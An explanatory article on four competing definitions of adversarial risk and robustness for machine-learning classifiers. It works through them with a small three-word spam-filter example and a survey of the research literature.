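# Four Definitions of Adversarial Robustness: Error-Region, Prediction-Change, Corrupted-Input and Strong

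## What an adversarial example is and why its definition is disputed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier err. A classifier assigns each input a label, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Its adversarial robustness is its ability to withstand such alterations. Researchers agree on this general idea but disagree on what counts as an error. It could mean that the classifier's new output differs from its output before the alteration, from the correct label of the original input, or from the correct label of the altered input, and these comparisons can give different results. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions then in use by which comparison each one uses, and what follows is based on their scheme.

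Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace adversarial examples to work on spam filters in 2004 and 2005, which showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool a simple filter and leave the message readable. Spammers misspelled the words that gave them away and added words typical of legitimate mail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which made the subject widely known. They took photographs that AlexNet, an image-recognition network, labelled correctly, and for each one they computed a very small change in the pixel values that would make AlexNet give it a different, chosen label. The original and altered pictures look the same to a person, but AlexNet labelled every altered picture in their published illustration "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such examples was 0.006508,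 with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

That paper already defines success in more than one way. In the optimisation problem that Szegedy and colleagues solved, success depends only on whether the network outputs the chosen label. Elsewhere they describe an adversarial example as a correctly classified image altered so that the network misclassifies it, which also depends on the image's correct label. The difference hardly mattered for their purposes because they assumed that a small perturbation cannot change what an image shows.

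### Labels, distances and standard risk

The original point x is an input drawn from the data, and the perturbed point x' is the input an adversary replaces it with. The classifier h gives x the label h(x), and the ground truth c gives it the correct label c(x). *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption behind c, which is that each input has one fixed correct label, such as the label a person would give to an image. The standard risk μ is the probability that h mislabels an unperturbed point, μ = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], and the error region is the set of all points where h and c differ.

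Defining "slightly" requires a measure of distance and a limit. The limit is the perturbation budget r, and the points within distance r of x form the ball of radius r around x. The choice of distance depends on the data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value. In their best-known picture the budget was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The ball around a photograph contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than 0.007. Other authors use Euclidean distance. For strings of bits the usual choice is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ.

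The bit-string example is a small spam filter that checks emails for three words, "winner", "prize" and "claim". It represents each email by three bits, in that order, with 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent. Suppose an email is spam exactly when it contains "winner" and "prize", but the filter has learned to flag only emails that contain all three words. The filter then errs only on 110, which is spam that it lets through. If all eight strings are equally likely, μ = 1/8. With a budget of r = 1, the adversary can add or delete at most one word, so the ball around 111 consists of 111, 011, 101 and 110.

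### One formula, four conditions

Adversarial risk is the probability that a random point has a successful attack within budget. All the definitions share one form:

adversarial risk at budget r = Pr over x of [there is an x' in the ball of radius r around x that satisfies A]

They differ only in the condition A.

| Definition | Condition A | Target region for x |
|---|---|---|
| Error-region (ER) | h(x') ≠ c(x') | every point that h mislabels |
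| Prediction-change (PC) | h(x') ≠ h(x) | every point to which h gives a different label than to x |
| Corrupted-input (CI) | h(x') ≠ c(x) | every point to which h gives a label other than the true label of x |
| Strong | h(x') ≠ c(x) and h(x') ≠ c(x') | every mislabelled point whose output also differs from the true label of x |

The names for these definitions vary. Many authors call the corrupted-input condition "corrupted instance", and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) equates it with what others call "constant-in-the-ball" risk. The corresponding name for the error-region condition is "exact-in-the-ball".

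The target region in the last column is the set of points that count as a successful attack for a given x. An attack on x is possible within budget r when the ball of radius r around x contains at least one of these points. Under the error-region definition, the target region is the same for every x. Under the prediction-change definition, it depends on the classifier's label for x, and under the corrupted-input and strong definitions, it depends on the true label of x.

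The four definitions give different results for the spam filter. Deleting "claim" from 111, a spam email that the filter catches, gives 110, which is still spam but gets through. This attack succeeds under all four definitions. Deleting "winner" instead gives 011, which also gets through but is no longer spam. This attack succeeds under PC because the filter's output has changed, and under CI because the output differs from the original email's true label. It fails under ER and the strong definition because the filter classifies 011 correctly. Adding "winner" to 010, a legitimate email, turns it into spam, but the filter still labels it legitimate, so the attack succeeds only under ER. Adding "claim" to 110, which the filter misclassifies, corrects the filter's output. This succeeds only under PC, because the output has changed.

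At r = 1, the adversarial risk of this filter is 1/2 under ER, PC and CI, and 1/4 under the strong definition. The first three risks are equal only by coincidence. Two definitions can give the same risk for the same classifier but count different inputs as vulnerable. Here, the vulnerable strings are 110, 111, 010 and 100 under ER, but 110, 111, 011 and 101 under PC and CI.

With a budget of zero, the adversary cannot change x. Adversarial risk then equals the standard risk μ under the error-region, corrupted-input and strong definitions, since each condition reduces to h(x) ≠ c(x). Under the prediction-change definition it is zero, because the prediction h(x) stays the same when x does.

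The second quantity, the robustness distance, dispenses with a fixed budget. For each x, take the smallest distance at which a successful attack exists, and then average over x:

robustness distance = expected value over x of [the smallest r for which some x' in the ball of radius r around x satisfies A]

Diochnos and colleagues call this "robustness". It has the same four variants, since A is again the only part that changes. Under ER, one string in the spam example is already in the error region, three are one bit away, three are two bits away and one is three bits away, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5 bits. Under PC the average is 13/8 = 1.625 bits. The two definitions therefore give different averages here, even though their risks at r = 1 are equal. Adversarial risk at r is the share of points whose smallest successful perturbation is no larger than r, while the robustness distance is the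 mean smallest successful perturbation over all points. This mean is infinite if some share of the points cannot be attacked successfully at any distance.

The condition "there is an x'" can cause a technical problem when inputs are continuous. The vulnerable points of a class are found by enlarging a target region by r in every direction. Pydi and Jog observe that when a Borel set is enlarged this way, the result may not be measurable, which leaves its probability undefined. They fix this in Euclidean space by using the wider family of Lebesgue measurable sets, for which the corrupted-input risk is always defined. The problem never arises for finite bit strings.

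### Existence is not findability

All four definitions concern whether a successful x' exists, not whether an attacker could find it. Diochnos and colleagues note that the search might be computationally infeasible. Their definitions also assume an adversary has full access to the classifier, the ground truth and the data distribution. A low adversarial risk is therefore a strong assurance, because it covers attackers of unlimited skill and computing power, while a high risk is less of a threat than a working attack.

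How hard it is to find an adversarial example depends on the search method. On images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that computed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, whereas random noise more than fifteen times as large left it at 51%. Adversarial points can thus lie very close to an image and be nearly impossible to hit by chance, yet easy to find by optimisation. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues calculates only once how the classifier's loss responds to each pixel, then shifts every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss.

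*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a classifier that is safe because its adversarial examples, though they exist, are too hard to find. The construction starts with a problem whose classifier is vulnerable and adds a short digital signature to every input. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but only the holder of a private key can feasibly produce it. Each input also contains the public key, encoded so that a small perturbation cannot turn it into a different key. The new classifier checks the signature first and refuses to answer if it is invalid, so an adversary who alters the input must supply a valid signature for the altered version. Such a signature exists, is short enough to fit within the perturbation budget, and could be found by exhaustive search, but no polynomial-time attacker can find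 it without breaking standard cryptographic assumptions. In a second construction, the classifier has two labels and may not refuse to answer. Its risk is almost zero against efficient attackers, but about 1/2 if every adversarial example that exists is counted, whether or not an attacker could feasibly find it.

These problems are artificial, built to separate the two notions, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible for image classification. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proves a contrasting result for product distributions, in which each coordinate varies independently, as in uniformly random bit strings. If the classifier starts with a constant error rate, a polynomial-time attack can find adversarial examples by changing on the order of √n of the n coordinates. Whether adversarial examples can exist but be computationally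 infeasible to find therefore depends on the problem.

### Where the four definitions come from

Diochnos and colleagues presented their taxonomy at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2018. They had noticed that papers that seemed to study the same subject compared a model's output on the perturbed point with different things. Szegedy and colleagues, and others after them, compared it with the model's output on the original point. A line of work inspired by robust optimisation compared it with the true label of the original point. At least one paper, on data spread over high-dimensional spheres, implicitly compared it with the true label of the perturbed point. Diochnos and colleagues formally defined all three versions, compared them in depth on a simple learning problem, and recommended the last of these, the error-region definition, as the default. *The Curse of Concentration in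 Robust Learning* (2018) also distinguishes prediction change from the error region and covers prediction change in a separate appendix.

The fourth condition comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), in which Suggala and colleagues proposed that a perturbation should not count as adversarial if it changes the label given by a reference classifier, which stands in for the truth. Diochnos and colleagues named the resulting notions "strong" adversarial risk and robustness. They regarded the condition as a hybrid of the error-region and corrupted-input definitions and did not study it directly.

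The taxonomy did not lead researchers to agree on one definition. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, remarked that authors often leave the precise definition implicit, and three years later Pydi and Jog wrote that no definition of adversarial risk had universal agreement. More recent papers also use different definitions. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, compare the output with the true label of the crafted input, which is the error-region condition. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) allows only perturbations that leave the true label unchanged, which is close to the strong definition. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses the corrupted-input condition.

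Having several definitions does little harm in many experiments. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that ER, PC and CI nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and small perturbations almost never change the true label. The harm can be considerable in theoretical work, and Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that confusing the definitions has produced claims that only seem to contradict each other. For example, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that Shafahi and colleagues proved that even a classifier that never errs must have adversarial examples if the data are high-dimensional and spread out widely enough. Under the error-region definition, such a classifier has none at any budget, because there is no mislabelled point for the adversary to reach. Both statements are true because the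 proof concerns changes of prediction, while the error-region definition requires a wrong answer.

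## The error-region definition

Under the error-region definition, an attack on x succeeds when the classifier h mislabels the perturbed point x', so that h(x') ≠ c(x'), where c gives the true label. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the resulting risk "exact-in-the-ball" risk, because a point is safe only if h matches c at every point in the ball around it.

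### One target for every starting point

Neither h(x) nor c(x) appears in this condition, so the adversary always aims at the same set, the error region E = {z : h(z) ≠ c(z)}. The original point matters only as the place where the adversary starts. If d(x, E) stands for the distance from x to the nearest point of E, the general formulas for adversarial risk and robustness distance shorten to

ER risk at budget r = Pr[d(x, E) ≤ r]

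ER robustness distance = expected value of d(x, E)

For the three-word spam filter, whose only error is the string 110, the ER risk is 1/2 at budget 1, 7/8 at budget 2 and 1 at budget 3.

The ER risk equals the standard risk μ when r = 0. It never falls below μ as the budget grows, because a larger ball contains every smaller one with the same centre. If h equals c everywhere, E is empty, so the ER risk is 0 at every budget and the robustness distance is infinite.

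Because the error region is fixed, robustness under this definition depends on how much of the data lies close to a set of a given probability. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), in which Diochnos and colleagues found this definition implicit, treats robustness this way. It shows that, among all error regions of a given probability on a sphere, the one farthest from the data on average is a cap, the piece that a single flat cut slices off. It then compares three trained networks with this optimum, estimating each network's error rate from a million random points and its average distance to the nearest error by running a 1,000-step search from each of 100 random points. All three distances were close to the largest possible for the networks' error rates. On this data set, then, the networks were vulnerable because they made some errors at all, and moving those errors elsewhere would hardly have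 helped.

### When the truth changes and the answer does not

Suppose the classifier labels x correctly, and an attack on x succeeds under ER but not under prediction change. The prediction has not changed, so h(x') = h(x) = c(x). The attack succeeds under ER, so h(x') ≠ c(x'). Therefore c(x') ≠ c(x), which means the perturbation changed the true label but not the prediction. Such an attack also fails under the corrupted-input and strong definitions, since both require an output that differs from c(x). For correctly classified points, this is the only kind of attack that succeeds under ER alone.

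A small change to an input can change its true label, as adding "winner" to the legitimate email 010 did. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, gives the example of a handwritten three that a small alteration turns into an eight. A classifier that still answers "three" is then wrong, even though its prediction hasn't changed.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) deliberately constructs attacks of this sort. The data lie on two concentric spheres, and a point's true label is the sphere it lies on. The classifier uses only some of the coordinates, so an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the coordinates the classifier ignores. This changes the true label but not the classifier's output.

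A filter that labels every email legitimate is an extreme case of this failure, because no alteration can change its output. Its error region still consists of both spam strings, 110 and 111, so its ER risk is 1/4 at budget 0 and 3/4 at budget 1. Its robustness distance is 1 bit, shorter than the three-word filter's 1.5 bits.

### The case for making it the default

Gourdeau and colleagues distinguish two ideas called robustness, the classifier's fidelity to the truth and the sensitivity of its output to corruption of the input. They favour the exact-in-the-ball risk because they want an adversary's power to lie in finding points where the classifier differs from the true labelling function. Under the constant-in-the-ball risk, even the true labelling function can have positive risk. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* starts from the similar premise that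 the true labelling function has no adversarial perturbations, so finding one always reveals a flaw in the classifier. The paper nevertheless measures robust accuracy by the stability of the prediction, and states that this does not measure correctness.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) observes that when the input domain is connected, requiring a constant label around every point can force a single label on the whole domain, which makes the classifier useless. Requiring correct labels around every point avoids this problem, because the classifier may change its label wherever the true label changes.

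Diochnos and colleagues also argue for keeping the definition of a quantity separate from the means of computing it. They accept that the other definitions can approximate adversarial risk when nobody knows the true label of x', but one can judge an approximation only against something defined independently of it. One can ask whether corrupted-input risk is wrong, and by how much, when it is used as an estimate of ER risk, but not when it is used as the definition of adversarial risk, even if perturbations change the true label.

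This argument shows that ease of measurement cannot settle what robustness means. It does not show that everyone who studies robustness is interested in misclassification, and Diochnos and colleagues advocate the ER definition only for settings where the adversary aims to have the perturbed input misclassified. Gourdeau's later work is also more permissive than the word "default" suggests. In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022), Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues hold that the choice of definition should depend on the learning problem, and that ER may suit problems where much of the data lies near the boundary between classes. Gourdeau's thesis illustrates the contrast with two standard image datasets. Boats and dogs in CIFAR-10 are far apart, so stability is a reasonable demand, while some handwritten digits in MNIST are close to being other digits. The thesis adopts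 the exact-in-the-ball risk partly because researchers understand it less well than the alternative.

### Nobody has labelled the perturbed point

Checking whether h(x') ≠ c(x') requires the true label of x', a point the adversary has just created, and a data set does not contain that label. Liu therefore sets the error-region definition aside and works mainly with the corrupted-input definition, which needs only the label of the original point. Gourdeau and colleagues, who use the error-region definition, concede in their 2019 paper that needing the true label of x' is an obvious disadvantage.

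Distinguishing the definition of ER risk from its estimation partly answers the objection. Standard risk also refers to a distribution that nobody can observe in full, and researchers estimate it from a labelled test set. But while a random labelled sample gives a fair estimate of standard risk, correct labels for every test point can still leave ER risk undetermined, because the error region may begin right beside those points. Estimating ER risk therefore requires information about the correct labels between the data points.

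For some problems, the true labels of perturbed points are available. In the concentric spheres problem, a known rule gives the label of every point, so any point reached in a search can be checked for error. On bit strings, a learner that can query the label of any string can check every string in a ball. For images, people can label the perturbed pictures. With continuous inputs, a ball contains infinitely many points, so they cannot all be checked individually. Gourdeau and colleagues note that the constant-in-the-ball risk has the same problem. They suggest that knowing more about the true labels and the classifier, such as a wide margin between classes, could make either calculation finite.

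Their 2022 paper studies a stronger source of information, called a local equivalence query. The learner submits its current classifier and a training point to an oracle. The oracle either confirms that the classifier and the truth agree everywhere within a set radius of that point, or returns a nearby point where they differ. If the radius equals the adversary's budget, the answer shows whether the training point is vulnerable under ER, and the learner can revise the classifier and ask again. If the radius is smaller, the oracle does not detect errors just beyond it. An attack program that finds mislabelled points could imperfectly replace the oracle, and the procedure would then resemble adversarial training, in which developers add misclassified inputs to the training data. But the program needs c(x') to recognise a mistake, so it does not remove the need for labels.

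The objection is therefore serious for measurement but has much less force against theorems. Gourdeau points out that many guarantees in her thesis hold whether or not the learning algorithm can estimate its ER risk, and a proof about the size and position of the error region needs no labelled examples.

### Some inputs may have no true label

The formula also requires c to have a value at every point of every ball, and a ball may contain inputs that never occur in nature. Gourdeau and colleagues cite Baum and Lang's 1992 observation that when a learning algorithm generated handwritten characters for people to label, the characters often looked meaningless to them. If an image depicts no digit, it has no correct digit label against which to judge the classifier.

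One reply is to restrict the perturbations available to the adversary. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* counts a perturbation as adversarial only if the perturbed point stays within the input domain, arguing that a classifier is not required to handle points outside it. *Adversarial Spheres* likewise searches for errors only on the surface where the data lie. In the ER formula, this restriction replaces the ball around x with the part of it inside the domain.

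The ER risk then depends on which inputs the domain includes. An example that Gourdeau and colleagues give for bit strings can be adapted to spam. Suppose an email is spam exactly when it contains "prize", the filter flags exactly those emails that contain "winner", and the two words always appear together in real mail. The filter never errs on real mail, so its standard risk is 0, and no sample of real mail could reveal the difference between the two rules. But adding or deleting either word makes the filter misclassify the email, so the ER risk at a budget of one word is 1.

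If the domain contains only emails that actually occur, the adversary must change both words or neither, and the ER risk drops to 0 at every budget. This understates the risk, because an email containing "prize" without the other word has a clear true label under the rule, and a spammer could send one even if nobody has yet. Restricting the domain answers the objection only if it excludes inputs that have no label and keeps those that are just absent from the data.

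Ambiguous inputs are harder to handle. Diochnos and colleagues mention images so confusing that a person with little time to look might reasonably answer "I do not know", and compare this with models of learning in which a teacher may decline to give a label. One could exclude such images from the domain, or make "unknown" a label, and then a classifier that always names an object is wrong on all of them. The two choices can give very different risks, because ambiguous images tend to lie between classes, where small perturbations lead.

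### Noisy labels

So far each input has had one fixed label, but many data sets contain inputs that don't, because people disagree or the input leaves the answer uncertain. In 2018, a NeurIPS reviewer raised the resulting problem with Diochnos and colleagues. The Bayes-optimal classifier gives each input its most probable label. When labels are noisy, the reviewer wrote, this classifier has an ER risk of 0 but a positive standard risk, so an adversary appears to make it more accurate.

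Suppose recipients decide what is spam, and for each of the eight strings one recipient in ten disagrees with the majority. The majority calls an email spam when it contains both "winner" and "prize", and the Bayes-optimal classifier follows that rule. If the rule is also c, the error region is empty and the ER risk is 0 at every budget. But the classifier disagrees with a randomly chosen recipient's label 10% of the time.

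The ER risk compares the classifier with the Bayes rule, while the standard risk in the objection compares it with a sampled label. The same mismatch appears with the three-word filter. The filter disagrees with the Bayes rule on one of the eight strings, 110, so its ER risk at budget 0 is 12.5%. Against sampled labels, it is wrong 90% of the time on 110 and 10% of the time on the other seven strings, or 20% overall. If both risks compare the classifier with the Bayes rule, they are equal at budget 0, and the adversary never lowers the risk.

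Using sampled labels for both would also restore the agreement, but the risk would then reflect the noise far more than the classifier. Suppose that each string in a ball of radius 1 receives its own independently sampled label. With four strings in the ball, the chance that at least one label contradicts the Bayes-optimal classifier is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, and this probability approaches 1 as the number of points in the ball grows. The Bayes rule is therefore the workable reference. With it, the ER risk measures only departures from the best possible rule, so anyone who wants the total error must report the noise separately. The constant-in-the-ball risk avoids this complication because it needs only one label, sampled at the original point.

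*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) proposes a measure that accounts for the noise by comparing probabilities instead of single labels. It compares the model's probabilities for the possible labels with the true probabilities at each x' in the ball, and records the largest gap. In the spam example, a model that gives the majority label a probability of 90% at every string has no gap. A model that gives it 100% would choose the same labels and have the same ER risk of 0, but this measure would penalise its overconfidence.

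## The prediction-change definition

Under the prediction-change definition, an attack that changes x to x' succeeds when h(x') ≠ h(x), whatever the correct labels are. A researcher can therefore apply the definition without knowing the correct label of x', or even of x, which avoids the main practical difficulty of the error-region definition.

Let T(x) = {z : h(z) ≠ h(x)} be the target region for x, and d(x, T(x)) the distance from x to its nearest point. The general formulas then become

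PC risk at budget r = Pr[some x' in the ball of radius r around x lies in T(x)]

PC robustness distance = expected value of d(x, T(x))

### Asking for a particular label

A spammer wants the filter to answer "legitimate" and gains nothing from a change in the other direction. For adversaries of this kind, the appendix to *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* gives a targeted version, in which the new label must be a chosen label ℓ:

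targeted PC risk at budget r = Pr[h(x') = ℓ for some x' in the ball of radius r around x]

targeted PC robustness distance = expected distance from x to the nearest point that h labels ℓ

Both formulas include the points that h already labels ℓ, which are at distance zero. With a budget of zero, the targeted risk is therefore the share of inputs that h labels ℓ, while the untargeted risk is 0. The difference is large for the three-word spam filter, which flags only 111.

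| | Target "legitimate" | Target "spam" | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at budget 0 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Risk at budget 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Risk at budget 2 | 1 | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| Robustness distance in bits | 1/8 | 12/8 | 13/8 |

The risk of 7/8 in the first row involves no attack, because the filter lets those seven strings through unaltered. Szegedy and colleagues, whose attack also aims at a chosen label, set such cases aside as trivial. Finding the shortest perturbation exactly is hard, so they approximated it by minimising the sum of the network's loss for the chosen label and a penalty on the perturbation's size.

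With more than two labels, the untargeted distance from x is the shortest of the distances to the other labels, so an attack that must produce a particular label has to move x at least as far. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the extra distance for image classifiers at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. It was modest and shrank as the resolution rose.

### Distance to the decision boundary

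A classifier's decision boundary is the surface where its label changes. The shortest perturbation that changes the prediction moves x just across this surface, so the PC robustness distance is the average distance from the data to the decision boundary. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) defined robustness this way for two-label classifiers that output the sign of a function f. For each x, they used the length of the smallest perturbation that switches the sign.

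If f is linear, with f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary is flat and its distance from x is |f(x)|/‖w‖. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is perpendicular to it. A random perturbation in d dimensions is mostly parallel to the boundary, with only about 1/√d of its length in the perpendicular direction. Fawzi and colleagues proved that random noise must be longer than the shortest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √d to be likely to change a linear classifier's label.

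Most decision boundaries are curved, and no simple formula gives the distance from a point to a curved boundary. The attack in *DeepFool* (2015) replaces the classifier's function f with a linear approximation at the current point, moves to where the approximation equals zero, and repeats these steps until the label changes. The resulting perturbation may not be the shortest. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) observes that the shortest perturbation must meet the boundary at a right angle, and that DeepFool's generally do not. The length of any perturbation that changes the label is therefore an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. A certified radius, within which the prediction provably cannot change, is a lower limit.

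Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the use of this distance with small square images of d pixels. Images in one class contain a vertical line, and images in the other contain a horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical class and darker by a in the horizontal class. A linear classifier that only adds up the pixel values labels every image correctly, because the totals differ. But every image is only √d·a from the boundary, and subtracting a from each pixel of a vertical-line image reaches it. As a shrinks, the distance approaches zero while the accuracy stays at 100%. They also built a quadratic classifier for 2 × 2 images that responds to the direction of the line. The smallest perturbation that changes its answer visibly alters the line. Both classifiers have zero standard risk, so only the distance shows that the linear one relies on a faint difference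 in brightness.

### Measuring without labels

None of these calculations uses correct labels. To estimate the PC risk of a spam filter, a researcher can collect emails without reading or labeling them, record the filter's predictions, and search near each email for one that the filter classifies differently. This search can miss successful attacks.

Developers can also use this in training. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split a classifier's risk under attack into one part for its ordinary accuracy and another for the stability of its predictions. The stability part does not depend on labels, so they reduced it with unlabelled images, which improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a related method, robust self-training. A first model, trained on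 labelled data, assigns labels to the unlabelled data. A second model then learns from these labels with a training method that keeps its predictions stable under perturbation, so it learns stable but wrong predictions where the first model's labels were wrong.

### Stable errors

A classifier that gives every input the same label has a PC risk of 0 at every budget, because T(x) is empty for every x. Its robustness distance is infinite, or undefined in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, which defines that measure only for classifiers with more than one output. For the same reason, the paper's lower bounds on PC risk for concentrated inputs require that no single label cover almost all the data.

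PC risk can even rank classifiers in reverse order of quality. The table compares a perfect filter, which flags exactly the emails that contain both "winner" and "prize", the three-word filter, and the filter that labels everything legitimate.

| Filter | Accuracy | PC risk at one word | PC robustness distance | ER risk at one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 3/4 | 1.25 bits | 0 |
| Three-word | 87.5% | 1/2 | 1.625 bits | 1/2 |
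| Always "legitimate" | 75% | 0 | infinite | 3/4 |

The fewer emails a filter flags here, the farther most emails are from its decision boundary, and the more robust it appears under PC. Swapping a filter's two labels doesn't change its PC risk, because the boundary stays where it was. But the swap would reduce the three-word filter's accuracy from seven strings in eight to one in eight.

Trained models can show a milder form of this effect. Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on handwritten digits with increasingly heavy penalties on large weights. The test error rose from 7.4% to 9.4% to 20%, while the average distortion needed to defeat the classifier rose from 0.062 to 0.1 to 0.14, so the least accurate classifier was the hardest to attack. They measured the distortion that brings accuracy to zero. This is close to the PC distance but not identical, because an image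 the classifier already gets wrong needs no distortion. Fawzi and colleagues noted this difference between that measure and their own, which can only be larger.

### Counted corrections

Under PC, the string 110 counts as vulnerable only because adding "claim" corrects the three-word filter's answer. No other one-word change to the string succeeds.

Changes in the true label can have the same effect. The filter correctly passes 011 and correctly flags 111, so its answer should change when "winner" is added to 011. *Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus* (2025) gives a similar example from lock-and-key games, where removing a key can make a solvable level unsolvable, and a classifier that predicts solvability should then change its answer. For three of the filter's four vulnerable strings, 110, 011 and 101, the only successful one-word attack leads to 111, which the filter labels correctly.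 The fourth, 111, is the only string from which a one-word change can produce a new answer that is wrong.

One reason to count corrections anyway is that a change of prediction reveals an error whenever x and x' have the same true label. At least one of the two predictions must then be wrong, even if nobody knows which. This inference fails for 011 and for the game level, where the true label also changed.

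Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, ask whether a misclassified input with a correctly classified neighbour should itself count as an adversarial example for that neighbour. Their definition avoids this question by counting an attack on x only if the classifier initially labels x correctly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call prediction change a common way to define adversarial examples, but they also calculate their attack success rate only on images that the classifier initially gets right. Both approaches require the true label of x, so neither works with unlabelled data.

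### Reading stability beside accuracy

The objection to the definition is that a classifier can score well by being consistently wrong. Its defenders can reply that it is meant to measure stability, not correctness. Fawzi and colleagues treat risk and robustness as two distinct properties, and they give the constant classifier as an example of robustness without accuracy. Reporting the always-legitimate filter's accuracy alongside its PC risk makes it clear that the filter is not a good one.

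Liu still uses the definition in this way in 2026, because a model's accuracy on perturbed inputs depends as much on its stability as on its ordinary accuracy. Liu considers a given perturbation of each input, which need not be the worst one in a ball. Let A be the ordinary accuracy, S the probability that the prediction stays the same under the perturbation, and P the probability that the prediction on the perturbed input matches the original true label. Liu's formula, rearranged, is

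P = A·S + (1 − A)(1 − S)

The first term covers correct predictions that the perturbation leaves unchanged, and the second covers wrong predictions that it corrects. With 90% accuracy and 80% stability, P is 74%, including 2 percentage points from corrected predictions. If accuracy is only 30%, raising stability from 80% to 100% lowers P from 38% to 30%, because the perturbation no longer corrects any mistakes.

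Liu states this result for any number of labels, as long as the true labels and the predictions are both evenly spread, but that condition is not enough. With three labels, a wrong answer may change into another wrong answer, and even with two, the perturbation may change right answers more often than wrong ones. The formula holds for two labels if right and wrong answers are equally likely to change. Otherwise, an accuracy of 90% and a stability of 80% are compatible with any P from 70% to 90%, depending on which answers change. Accuracy and stability together are more informative than either alone, but they do not determine how often the model is right under perturbation.

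Considering accuracy alongside PC risk also doesn't resolve the case of the perfect filter, which has an accuracy of 100% and a PC risk of 3/4 at a budget of one word. A classifier that is always right changes its label wherever the true label changes, so its PC risk at budget r equals the label-change rate τ, the share of points x for which some permitted x' has a different true label. This risk is positive whenever some of the data lie within the budget of a true class boundary, and the classifier could reduce it only by giving wrong answers there.

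The linear classifier in the line example also has perfect accuracy and a high PC risk once the budget exceeds √d·a. This risk is a real weakness, because a slight change in brightness leaves a vertical line vertical. Accuracy and PC risk alone cannot distinguish this classifier from the perfect spam filter. Doing so requires knowing whether the true label changes between x and x', which the prediction-change definition does not require. For photographs and very small pixel changes, τ is usually close to zero, so a high PC risk in an accurate classifier indicates a fault.

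## The corrupted-input definition

Under the corrupted-input definition, an attack succeeds when the classifier's output on the perturbed point x' differs from the true label of the original point x, that is, when h(x') ≠ c(x). Unlike the prediction-change definition, it depends on the true label, which a labelled data set already contains. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) describes the classifier's task under this definition as finding the label of the untampered x from the corrupted x' alone.

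The target region for x is W(x) = {z : h(z) ≠ c(x)}, and the general formulas become

CI risk at budget r = Pr[some x' in the ball of radius r around x lies in W(x)]

CI robustness distance = expected value of d(x, W(x))

If the classifier mislabels x, then x itself lies in W(x) and the adversary need not change anything. If the classifier labels x correctly, h(x) and c(x) are the same, and an attack succeeds under CI exactly when it succeeds under prediction change. The risk therefore splits into two parts:

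CI risk at budget r = μ + Pr[h(x) = c(x) and some x' in the ball has h(x') ≠ h(x)]

For the three-word spam filter at a budget of one word, the parts are 1/8 and 3/8. The string 110 still counts as vulnerable, but now because the filter already misclassifies it, rather than because a change could correct the label. The filter that labels everything legitimate had a PC risk of 0, but its CI risk is 1/4 at every budget, equal to its standard risk. Its robustness distance is still infinite.

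A point x is safe under CI only if h gives the true label of x everywhere in the ball around x. Gourdeau and colleagues call the measure "constant-in-the-ball" risk because h must therefore be constant on the ball.

### Predicting what lies behind a corrupted input

The definition grew out of research on prediction from unreliable observations. In *Robust Probabilistic Inference*, Mansour, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz (2015) studied a zero-sum game in which an adversary picks a rule for modifying the observations and a predictor tries to infer the underlying state of nature from the modified observations. In the talk *Robust Learning and Inference*, Mansour distinguishes an adversary who must choose the rule in advance from one who chooses it after seeing the uncorrupted input. The second is closer to the adversary in all four definitions, who sees x before choosing x'.

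Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, study a similar game for classification, in which the adversary can replace an input with any of m corrupted versions. The value of the game is the lowest error rate a learner can achieve against this adversary. They also give an algorithm that learns from uncorrupted examples and returns a classifier whose error on corrupted inputs is nearly the lowest possible within its class.

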